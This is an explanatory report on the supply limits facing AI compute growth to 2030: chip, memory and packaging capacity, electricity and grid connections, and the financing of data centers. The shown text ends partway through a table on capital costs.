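TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses these machines to make chips for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a manufacturing process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for its 3-nanometer process because of high demand from AI customers. Wallstreetcn's transcript of the October call lists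 new 3-nanometer factories that will start production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027, and in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for its newer 2-nanometer process in 2027.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The processor has to read the model's numbers from memory for every token it generates, and slow memory leaves it idle. SK hynix, a South Korean company, is one of three main suppliers. Its M15X plant will reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and the first factory at its Yongin site will add output in 2027. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, because new factories take a long time to build and the most advanced manufacturing processes are difficult.

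Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing method, EMIB, because customers that package their chips elsewhere can still buy TSMC's wafers. TSMC is developing a new packaging method, but in April Wei expected production to be a couple of years away.

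Installing servers is the quickest step. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave needed about three months to turn delivered hardware into revenue-generating capacity in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that constructing a one-gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, the computing power of the largest data center would then be growing about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold recently.

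### Memory as the tightest link

Memory is probably the scarcest of these supplies in late 2026. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix's customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. The company considers its memory output "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That assessment includes orders still under negotiation, but signed contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

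Some customers are redesigning their products to use less memory. 1,200 memory chips can make 100 stacks of 12 layers or 150 stacks of eight, so a customer can build 50% more AI processors, each with a third less memory. SK hynix expects larger chips in the next generation to make up much of the difference.

Profits also point to memory:

| Third quarter of 2026 | ASML | TSMC | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
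| Revenue growth on a year earlier | 55% | 51% | 328% |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue | 44% | 59% | 80% |

Margins depend on pricing policy as well as scarcity, so the table probably exaggerates the gap in scarcity between memory and wafers. Wei said he was "jealous" of memory makers' margins, but that TSMC's customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold price increase. The main constraint can also change within months. In April an analyst on TSMC's call said customers were calling wafers the biggest constraint, and by July Wei was emphasizing packaging.

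### How long training can outgrow chip supply

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The 2.5-fold growth combines a rise of about 70% a year in spending on chips with a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar.

If sales keep growing at this rate, the world's total stock of AI chips will eventually grow at the same rate. Training compute can then grow faster only if developers use a rising share of the stock. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year doubles its share every year:

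share after t years = s × (5 ÷ 2.5)^t = s × 2^t

Here s is the starting share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Suppliers had sold the equivalent of 20 million, of which 12–16 million were probably running, depending on how long installation took.

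| End of year | OpenAI's share if its compute grows fivefold a year | Share if it grows fourfold, its recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10–15% | 10–15% |
| 2026 | 20–30% | 16–24% |
| 2027 | 40–60% | 26–38% |
| 2028 | 80–120% | 41–61% |

If its compute grew fivefold annually, OpenAI would need every AI chip in the world by some point between autumn 2028 and spring 2029. Its rivals could not also grow that fast for that long. The five developers with the most compute probably used a little under half of the world total at the end of 2025, so their combined share could only about double, which would take one year at these rates.

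A single training run has more room to grow, because it uses only part of its developer's chips. A run on the fivefold trend at the end of 2025 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, twice as many as Grok 4. In four months, 16 million H100s at 30% utilization perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, so the run would have used about 2% of them. If one developer eventually controlled half of the world's chips and devoted half of those to a single run, the run's share could rise from 2% to 25%, which would take about 3.6 years if it doubled every year. The trend would then last until the middle of 2029, or somewhat later if runs also kept getting longer.

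AI chips can also take manufacturing capacity from other products. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third. But even if TSMC made nothing else, revenue from that category would grow by less than half.

Once developers can't increase their share of the chip supply, training compute can grow only as fast as that supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, spending would have to reach about $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Without the economic transformation needed to support that spending, Epoch AI expects growth to slow but continue, since even flat spending would enlarge the stock of chips for years.

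### More money for the same chips

When suppliers cannot quickly make more, extra spending mostly raises prices. Suppose a 1% rise in price brings ε% more supply. A 1% rise in spending then buys

ε ÷ (1 + ε) %

more chips, and higher prices absorb the rest. If ε is 4, buyers get 0.8% more chips. If ε is 0.25, they get only 0.2% more. This weakens the loop, because only the additional chips allow larger training runs. A loop gain of 1.2 in the first case would fall to 0.3 in the second if every other link stayed the same. Scarcity also lets developers charge their own customers more, which offsets some of the fall.

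Recent figures suggest that memory is close to the second case. SK hynix's revenue rose 32% in the third quarter, while its prices for DRAM, the ordinary type of memory chip also used in HBM stacks, rose by a percentage in the high twenties, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). Most of the growth therefore came from higher prices. For 2027 the company expects cloud providers to raise their capital spending by more than 60%, but the supply of DRAM to grow only about 25%. AI companies may still increase their own DRAM supply by more than 25% by outbidding phone and PC makers.

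In April 2026 Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion in the year and attributed $25 billion of it to higher prices for components such as chips, according to The Standard's *Microsoft expects strong cloud business growth, plans record capital spending* (2026). That $25 billion, about 13% of a budget Microsoft has since reduced, would have bought no extra capacity.

The money becomes profit for the suppliers. SK hynix made an operating profit of about $62 billion in the third quarter, more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Samsung, another large memory maker, forecast that its operating profit for the quarter would rise more than 780%, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

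SK hynix will spend some of this profit on new factories and plans much higher capital spending in 2027. It is also returning about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders this year. It has 98.7 trillion won more cash than debt, so it has the money to expand faster. But its managers warned that more factories do not necessarily bring more output, because advanced memory takes more resources to make and finer manufacturing processes add less output than they used to.

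Investors can mistake a shortage for proof of lasting demand. Korea JoongAng Daily credited SK hynix's results with easing fears of an AI bubble, and the company's shares rose 10.9% that day. But orders also depend on how scarce buyers think the product is. A buyer that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of what it orders has a reason to order 200. If every buyer does this, orders can reach twice the supply even when supply would meet everyone's needs.

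Wei discounts his customers' forecasts for a similar reason. He believes each customer tells him the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centers, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

SK hynix's contracts are stronger evidence of demand than requests are, because they require deposits and set a price range. They show that cloud companies are willing to pay, but not that those companies will earn the money back. SK hynix is also protecting itself against a fall in demand. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, report that the company will build factory shells early but open their clean rooms in phases and install equipment only as demand requires.

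### A scenario study of scarce memory

In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (July 2026), Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN estimates how much a long memory shortage would add to the cost of training. He compares a base case, in which HBM prices return to normal from 2028, with a case in which the shortage lasts until 2030.

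He starts from a frontier run costing $1.5 billion in 2026 and assumes that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The price of each operation falls by 25% a year in the base case but only 10% in the shortage case, because memory makes up 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. The cost of a run in 2030 is then

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × c)⁴

where c is 0.75 or 0.90. The second row of the table applies the same formula to fivefold growth.

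| Yearly growth in training compute | Prices normalize from 2028 | Shortage lasts until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Matsuoka) | $18 billion | $38 billion |
| Fivefold (trend since 2020) | about $300 billion | about $600 billion |

The shortage doubles the cost without adding any compute. Matsuoka's figures also hold only if training grows no faster than chip supply, so he in effect assumes that developers have stopped increasing their share of the world's chips. He is also cautious about hardware progress. If performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, the run in the first row would cost about $12 billion.

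Events since July favor the shortage case. SK hynix now expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, whereas Matsuoka's base case has prices returning to normal in 2028. The company benefits when customers believe its forecast, but the contracts for 2027 and 2028 support it.

Matsuoka also finds that scarcity helps companies that bought their chips earlier. He measures the cost of moving a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) between memory and processor, since the speed of this transfer usually limits how fast a model can generate text. In 2026 it costs $0.174 for a newcomer buying Nvidia's GB300 chips and $0.054 for a company whose H100s have paid for themselves. His figures assume that chips last four years, that complete systems cost 1.5 times as much as their chips, and that electricity costs eight cents per kilowatt-hour. The newcomer pays 3.2 times as much in 2026 and 1.9 times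 as much in 2027, but later pays more than four times as much if the shortage persists.

He concludes that investors will recover the cost of the capacity already announced only if demand for tokens roughly doubles every year for four years. He puts the chance of a crash, in which new memory factories open as demand weakens, at 25%, and the chance of demand absorbing all the new supply at 20%. These odds are personal judgments, and he based part of his case for a slowdown on only a few weeks of data.

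### Export controls and Chinese memory

Export controls affect who gets scarce chips more than how many exist. When suppliers are sold out, a chip that the United States bars from sale in China usually goes to another buyer. Lifting the ban would therefore give frontier developers another competitor for the same chips. Chinese companies already compete for ordinary memory. Korean media reported in October that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance wanted long-term contracts with Samsung and SK hynix, some running through 2035.

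Export controls on chipmaking equipment can reduce the total supply of chips, because they stop China from building the most advanced factories. They have kept ASML's EUV machines out of the country, though China still accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter.

They also give China a reason to develop its own supply. Matsuoka argues that Chinese-made HBM protects the country from the global memory shortage. His main example is LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors, each with about 32 gigabytes of Chinese HBM. Together, the processors have as much HBM as about 4,600 GB300 chips. Colossus 1, a single American site, has more than 200,000 AI chips. LineShine shows that China can make HBM, but not yet that it can make enough to ease the shortage.

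### Microsoft's late capacity

Construction delays can hold down spending even when a company has the money. In October 2026, Microsoft reported capital spending of $45.2 billion for July to September, including equipment it leases, against a target of about $50 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*.

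The $4.8 billion shortfall almost matches the $5 billion Microsoft cut from its forecast for 2026. udn reports that the delays involved companies that rent out AI chips, and that some of the capacity will now arrive in the first half of 2027. Azure grew faster that quarter than investors had hoped, so weak demand does not explain the shortfall.

Two weeks earlier, TSMC had reported that its team had checked the progress and power supply of US data centers and found cloud companies well prepared. Both accounts could be true if the delays are mostly among smaller suppliers. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) suggests electricity shortages and local opposition may be involved.

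Neocloud shares fell that evening because investors expected these companies to bring capacity into use more slowly. Delay is expensive for a company that pays for its chips before it collects rent. A company that borrowed $10 billion for chips at 9% interest would pay about $75 million for each month of delay, while the chips lost value.

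## Limits set by electricity

A data center earns nothing until it has power, and connecting it to the grid often takes longer than building it. A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, but in many places a large customer waits five to ten years for a grid connection, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026). Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take about five. The IEA estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

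The power capacity of the largest data center has been doubling every ten months, so a company that applied for a grid connection five years ahead would have had to request 64 times the capacity of the largest site at the time.

### From chips to power

A training run usually needs its power in one place, because its chips work on a single model and constantly exchange results over short, very fast links. The amount is

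power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead

The watts per chip include each chip's share of its server and network, and the overhead factor covers cooling and electrical losses. If each chip takes 1,300 watts and the overhead factor is 1.15, the design target of the data-center company Edged US (2026), then 200,000 chips need 200,000 × 1,300 × 1.15 watts, or 299 megawatts. That nearly matches the 300 megawatts of xAI's Colossus when it had 200,000 chips.

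Newer chips draw more power, but computation per watt improves about 1.4-fold each year. If compute per run grows fivefold a year and runs get 1.4 times longer each year, the power needed for a run grows about 2.6-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, the power needed grows 3.6-fold a year, which would turn a one-gigawatt run into a 13-gigawatt run within two years. The power capacity of the largest site has grown only 2.3-fold a year.

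The supply also has to be steady. Data centers typically aim to lose power for no more than about five minutes a year, while weaker grids in advanced economies can fail for five to ten hours a year. Batteries and backup generators supply power during these outages.

### The outlook to 2030

In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA expects data centers to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, with AI sites responsible for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Their average power use would therefore rise from 55 gigawatts in 2025 to 114 in 2030.

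The IEA had forecast 950 terawatt-hours in April, so its outlook has risen only slightly, even though the largest technology companies planned to raise capital spending by about 75% this year. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment limit how fast the industry can grow.

Planned data-center capacity in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas far exceeds the peak demand their grids can now support. The IEA expects that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". In Texas, connection requests from large customers, mostly data centers, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Such queues overstate how much will be built, because a request costs far less than a data center and a developer can apply in several places. Many grid operators now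 require larger deposits and proof that a project is ready.

The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites, whose combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in the two years to September 2026 and should reach about 50 when they are complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

The outlook implies much slower growth in AI compute than in recent years. In the April projection, electricity use at AI-focused sites a little more than triples in five years, or grows about 1.25-fold a year. If computation per watt also rises 1.4-fold a year, compute at these sites would grow about 1.75-fold a year, compared with the recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales.

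The IEA's forecast is weak evidence that electricity is the main constraint. It starts from projections of how many servers manufacturers will ship, so a shortage of memory lowers it just as a shortage of power would. The IEA also cites analysts who think memory output can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. For the next year or two, chip supply probably limits how much AI capacity is added worldwide, and power determines which sites open on time.

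### What a six-month delay costs

If power reaches the one-gigawatt site six months after its $38 billion of servers, networking and buildings are in place, the owner still bears half a year's capital charge.

| One-gigawatt site, six months | Cost |
|---|---|
| Capital charge on servers and networking | $2.9 billion |
| Capital charge on buildings and power equipment | $0.9 billion |
| **Total cost of the delay** | **$3.8 billion** |
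| Electricity the site would have used | $0.2 billion |

The electricity figure assumes that the site runs at 70% of capacity and that power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, about the lowest price for large industrial users in states such as Texas and Louisiana. The IEA estimates the capital cost of an advanced site at $40–50 billion per gigawatt, which would raise the cost of the delay to $4–5 billion.

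At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity costs about $370 million a year, or 4% of the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion. Foxconn estimates a higher share, about 14%, for a site with Nvidia's newest chips. Even so, paying double the $60 price for ten years would add roughly as much cost as opening six months late, which explains why developers accept expensive power if it comes sooner.

If the owner has enough warning, it can send the chips to another site that has power, which reduces the cost of the delay to the $0.9 billion charge on the idle buildings.

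The developer that planned to use the site also loses sales. OpenAI has earned about $10 billion in revenue a year for each gigawatt it uses, so six months without one gigawatt could cost it around $5 billion. This loss overlaps with the owner's, because the developer would have paid its rent out of that revenue.

### Ways round the grid

Some developers build their own gas-fired power stations. Gas turbines are out of service 5–15% of the time, so a one-gigawatt data center needs 1.3–1.7 gigawatts of turbines to be as reliable as a grid connection. For less reliable turbines, the IEA puts the full cost of electricity in the United States at $180–220 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a one-gigawatt site would pay $0.7–1.0 billion a year more than at the cheapest grid price. If the turbines let it open six months earlier, the $3.8 billion saved would cover the extra cost for four to five years.

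On-site gas turbines may not arrive any sooner than a grid connection, because manufacturers have orders for years ahead. If a site relies on a single gas pipeline, a pipeline failure can also stop every turbine at once. In June 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) counted 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects planned for US data centers. Developers had begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030, enough for 9–20 gigawatts of data centers. That would cover 6–13% of the growth in US data-center capacity.

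Gas turbines also respond slowly. Chips in a training run start and stop together, so power demand can jump. One block of a data center went from 6 megawatts to 30 in a quarter of a second, while a typical small turbine needs about five minutes to reach full output from a cold start. Batteries can supply the extra power almost instantly. The IEA expects data centers to have 20–25 gigawatts of longer-duration batteries by 2030, up from about 5 gigawatts in 2025. Batteries only store electricity, so they can help a site through short peaks but cannot replace its main supply. Running a one-gigawatt site on batteries through a four-hour peak would take four gigawatt-hours of storage.

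#### Using less at peak times

Grids are built to meet demand in their busiest hours, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. A data center can therefore connect sooner if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power, an arrangement called a flexible or non-firm connection. If the site had to shut down completely for 100 hours a year, it would lose 1.1% of its computing time, worth about $100 million. A six-month delay would cost more than 30 times as much.

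Pausing work during the grid's busiest hours disrupts training little, because a developer can save its progress and resume later. It disrupts inference more if customers are also busiest then. A data center owner that has promised its tenant uninterrupted computing may need batteries or generators instead.

Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms and solar plants, are waiting for a grid connection. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them. That figure is what is technically possible, and regulators would first have to change their rules.

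#### Remote sites and divided runs

Training does not need to happen near users, so a developer could build wherever there is spare power. But Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. A remote site may need its own transmission line or power station, and it is harder to staff.

Another possibility is to split one training run among several sites, each drawing on a different grid. In a simple version, every site trains a copy of the model on different data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they propose to the model's parameters and average them. The time needed to send one set of changes is

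time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed

When training is split across sites, a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, produces 16 trillion bits to send between them at each step. A link that carries 100 trillion bits a second sends them in 0.16 seconds, while a link a hundred times slower takes 16 seconds. If a step takes ten seconds to compute, the fast link barely slows the run, but the slow one more than doubles the time per step unless the sites can keep computing while they wait. The developer therefore has to pay for very fast long-distance links, and a fault at one site can hold up the others. Splitting the run doesn't change the total demand for power, so it helps most where several grids each have a little to spare.

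### Who pays for the grid

A new data center can lower or raise other customers' bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours of electricity. A data center then buys another 5 terawatt-hours, and everyone pays the same rate.

| Case | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Fixed cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | $100 |
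| It uses spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 15 TWh | $67 |
| It needs new plants and lines | $1.7 billion | 15 TWh | $113 |
| It leaves after the utility has built them | $1.7 billion | 10 TWh | $170 |

Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA's data do not yet show a clear link between data-center growth and electricity prices. This is consistent with the table, in which the effect depends on a utility's spare capacity. The data are little help in assessing the last case, because most of the new plants and data centers are too recent for tenants to have left them.

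Wisconsin's regulator has tried to guard against that case. In April 2026 it approved a special rate for very large customers of the utility We Energies, who must have a credit rating of at least A- or post cash or a bank guarantee. Oracle, which is helping to develop a $15 billion campus in the state, has sued, arguing that the rule could cost it more than $100 million a year (Urban Milwaukee, *Oracle’s Credit Rating Cut Amid Data Center Legal Battle with WI Regulators*, 2026). In July S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, three steps below the Wisconsin requirement, because Oracle was spending on AI faster than it was earning money.

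The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, says households could have to pay for $7 billion of power plants and other equipment that We Energies is building only for data centers. The utility and its allies reply that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before anyone else was at risk. Oracle is unlikely to fail, but if it did, it would probably be during a general AI downturn, when the utility would struggle to find another customer for the plants.

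The $100 million is small compared with the $15 billion cost of the campus. But the rule makes the cost of electricity depend on a company's finances, so a developer that borrows heavily to build faster may have to set aside more cash for its power.

In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between US states, issued orders to six grid operators. State regulators still set most of the rates that households and businesses pay. Some AI developers have promised to pay for the grid upgrades they need, but this protects other customers only as long as the developer can keep its promise. Collateral of the kind Wisconsin requires still has value if the developer fails.

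Local opposition can stop a data center project no matter who pays for it. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to a count the IEA cites. Still, at least 37 states offered data centers tax incentives in late 2025.

Politics has since become less favorable. In November 2026 Texas elected as governor Gina Hinojosa, who has called for an immediate moratorium on data centers, and the winners in Ohio and Georgia had also campaigned to slow construction. The day after the election, one of CoreWeave's bonds fell as low as 79.5 cents on the dollar, according to Hindustan Times' *CoreWeave bonds hit record lows*. The company's borrowing costs had already jumped in October, so the election explains only part of the low price. Under a moratorium, sites that already have power could become more valuable, while a company with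 chips on order and no power connection would have nowhere to put them.

### Late power and lower credit ratings

A data center's lenders are repaid from rent, which may not start until the site has power. *Power without delivery*, from Moody's, warns that the gap between finishing construction and being ready to operate may be a growing financing risk. A long lease with a financially strong tenant limits that risk.

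S&P cut Edged Compute's secured bonds from BB+ to BB, both below investment grade, in late November 2026 because of transmission delays at the company's Chicago site, which is now due in 2028. The bonds are probably the $1.3 billion of notes that Edged US sold in April to build data centers in Atlanta and Chicago, both under long-term leases. At an assumed rate of 8%, interest on the notes is about $104 million a year, whether or not the Chicago tenant can move in.

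A one-step downgrade indicates a higher risk of default, which lowers the resale price of the company's bonds and raises the cost of its next loan, but it does not normally change the interest on bonds already sold. The downgrade came during a wider rise in credit spreads on data-center debt. CNA reports that investors now mark down bonds for projects with long timelines, so a developer with a secure power connection can borrow more cheaply than one still waiting in the queue.

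## Limits set by financing

The largest builders of data centers used to pay for them out of profits and had little need to borrow. Between 2018 and 2021, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle used a little over a third of their operating cash flow (the cash a company's business brings in) for capital expenditure, according to ICICI Bank research in NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026). The share rose to 45% in 2022–2025, and the bank expects it to reach 90% in 2026 and 104% in 2027. Above 100%, free cash flow is negative and a company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

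Alphabet passed that point for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. It also reported a record quarterly profit of $112 billion, but 69% of this came from paper gains on its shares in SpaceX and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

### Cash in the third quarter of 2026

The table gives third-quarter cash flows for the four largest hyperscalers.

| Billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
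|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 |
| **Total** | **175.5** | **201.5** | **−26.0** |

The Chinese broker China Securities puts the total at −$25.0 billion (中金在线, *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS*, 2026). This differs from Meta's figure by about $1 billion of lease payments, which Meta (2026) counts as capital expenditure and the broker leaves out.

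The Amazon row uses the broker's calculation because Amazon (2026) reports free cash flow only for twelve-month periods. That figure fell by $34.8 billion, from −$7.6 billion for the twelve months ending in June to −$42.4 billion for those ending in September. The drop fits the broker's estimate if Amazon's free cash flow was about $1.3 billion from July to September 2025. Other counts of Amazon's capital spending are up to $3 billion higher, depending on how they treat leases and incentives.

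Unusual items affected two of the results. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and without it the deficit would have been about $3.9 billion. Microsoft's surplus would have been smaller if its suppliers had delivered on time. But the trend does not depend on either. Over the year, the four companies' capital spending rose 108%, while their operating cash flow rose 10.4%. Their combined free cash flow over twelve months is still positive at $62.4 billion, down from the $209.1 billion Fitzgerald counted for a year earlier.

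Alphabet is raising money well ahead of its needs. It raised $41.1 billion from bonds and new shares in the third quarter, 4.5 times its deficit, and ended September with $265.1 billion of cash and securities. Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, according to ServerNews.

### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasts of next year's capital spending vary mainly because they cover different companies.

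| Forecaster | Companies covered | Capital spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Citi (July) | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | $801 billion |
| ICICI Bank | The same three, Microsoft, Oracle | $1.07 trillion |
| Bank of America (August) | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | about $1.2 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | ICICI's five and SpaceX | over $1.3 trillion |
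| TrendForce | ICICI's five and four Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion |

Citi's figure comes from TradingPedia's *AI Infrastructure Drives Hyperscaler Spending* (2026), Bank of America's from the business site Inc. Russia, and Goldman's from Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026). The other two are in S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

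Analysts have so far underestimated spending by hyperscalers. By August 2026, they had raised their 2027 estimates for five of these companies by an average of 183% from their first forecasts, compared with a usual revision of 33%, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026).

Small errors in these forecasts make a large difference to how much the companies must raise. ICICI's ratio implies operating cash flow of about $1.03 trillion in 2027 and a shortfall of $41 billion. If the companies spent $1.2 trillion, 12% more than forecast, the shortfall would be $172 billion. Similarly, Matt Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach its lowest point in 2027, at about −$200 billion. Brill manages investment-grade bonds at the fund company Invesco, which may own some of the debt he discusses.

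Forecasters also disagree about how long the deficits will last. Technology analyst Dan Ives expects free cash flow at the four largest companies to start recovering in the second half of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dan Ives Sees Cash Flow Rebound In MSFT, META, GOOGL, AMZN*. Citi expects it to stay negative at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta through 2028, while S&P and Brill expect no recovery before 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will speed up and spending growth will slow in 2028.

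### What lenders charge

According to a Reuters analysis in CNA, AI-related debt this year exceeds $500 billion, including $279 billion of bonds sold by hyperscalers, more than 2.5 times what they sold in all of 2025. The bank Wells Fargo's larger total of $623 billion covers debt across the whole technology sector. Wells Fargo also estimates that bonds have paid for about a third of this year's AI capital spending, a larger share than in the telecom or shale oil booms, according to Mint (2026).

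Brill lists borrowing of about $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. He says Microsoft has not borrowed this year, but Mint reports that the company completed a $25 billion bond sale in the autumn, so his list is probably out of date.

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above a safe benchmark, usually government bonds, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Reuters compared spreads on 110 AI-related bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033. The table gives the median increase over the three months to early December 2026.

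| Borrower | Rise in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Data-center projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 |

An extra 118 basis points on a new $1 billion bond costs $11.8 million a year. The tenant matters as much as the building. Spreads rose 61 basis points for Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data center to Amazon, and 290 for Helios, a campus that Galaxy leases to CoreWeave. Two projects are weak evidence, but lenders would have good reason to see Amazon as the safer tenant.

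### Why CoreWeave faces two interest rates

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5% in early December. At about the same time, it was offering lenders a new loan secured on Nvidia chips at 7–7.5%, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*. The yield, which is the return a buyer would earn at the bonds' current price, is roughly what CoreWeave would have to pay on new unsecured bonds. The interest on its existing bonds stays the same. The average cost of all its debt was 7.9% in September, 2.5 percentage points lower than a year earlier, according to Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine.

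CoreWeave takes out its secured loans through separate subsidiaries, with chips and customer contracts as security. Unsecured bondholders lend to the parent company, and if CoreWeave fails, they can claim only what remains after the secured lenders are repaid. CoreWeave's total debt is about $47 billion. CoreWeave (2026) reported that it made $207 million of operating income in the third quarter and owed $846 million in interest.

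A simple formula shows how much the claims matter:

yield = (1 + s) ÷ (1 − p × (1 − R)) − 1

Here s is the return on a safe loan, p is the chance that the borrower defaults in a given year and R is the fraction lenders recover if it does. Suppose s is 4.5% and CoreWeave has a 15% chance of defaulting. If secured lenders would recover five sixths of their money, they need a yield of 7.2%. If unsecured lenders would recover a quarter, they need 17.7%. The same chance of default therefore gives yields close to the actual ones for both groups. The real chance is probably below 15%, because investors also want extra return for taking risk and for holding bonds that are hard to sell.

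Interest rates on secured loans depend on who the borrower's customers are. CoreWeave's loans have cost between 2.25 and 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark overnight rate. Loans backed by contracts with investment-grade customers have rates near the bottom of that range, and loans backed by contracts with AI developers have rates near the top. On a $10 billion loan, the difference between the top and bottom of the range is $325 million a year in interest.

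Contract length matters too. In August CoreWeave paid the full 5.5 points on a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average three, according to its announcement. The lenders therefore rely on CoreWeave finding new customers for the chips for the last two years. That is more plausible now that CoreWeave is renewing contracts for older chips at 30–50% above the original prices.

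### The cost of capital on a $40 billion site

Interest rates affect scale through the capital charge. Bank of America estimates that a data center costs $49 million per megawatt, 78% of it for computing equipment, according to CNA's *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028*. At that rate, a $40 billion site would have about 820 megawatts, with $31.2 billion of equipment and $8.8 billion of buildings and power systems. The table uses a five-year life for the equipment and a twenty-year life for the rest.

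| Cost of capital | Yearly capital charge | Site that $9.3 billion a year can pay for |
|---|---|---|
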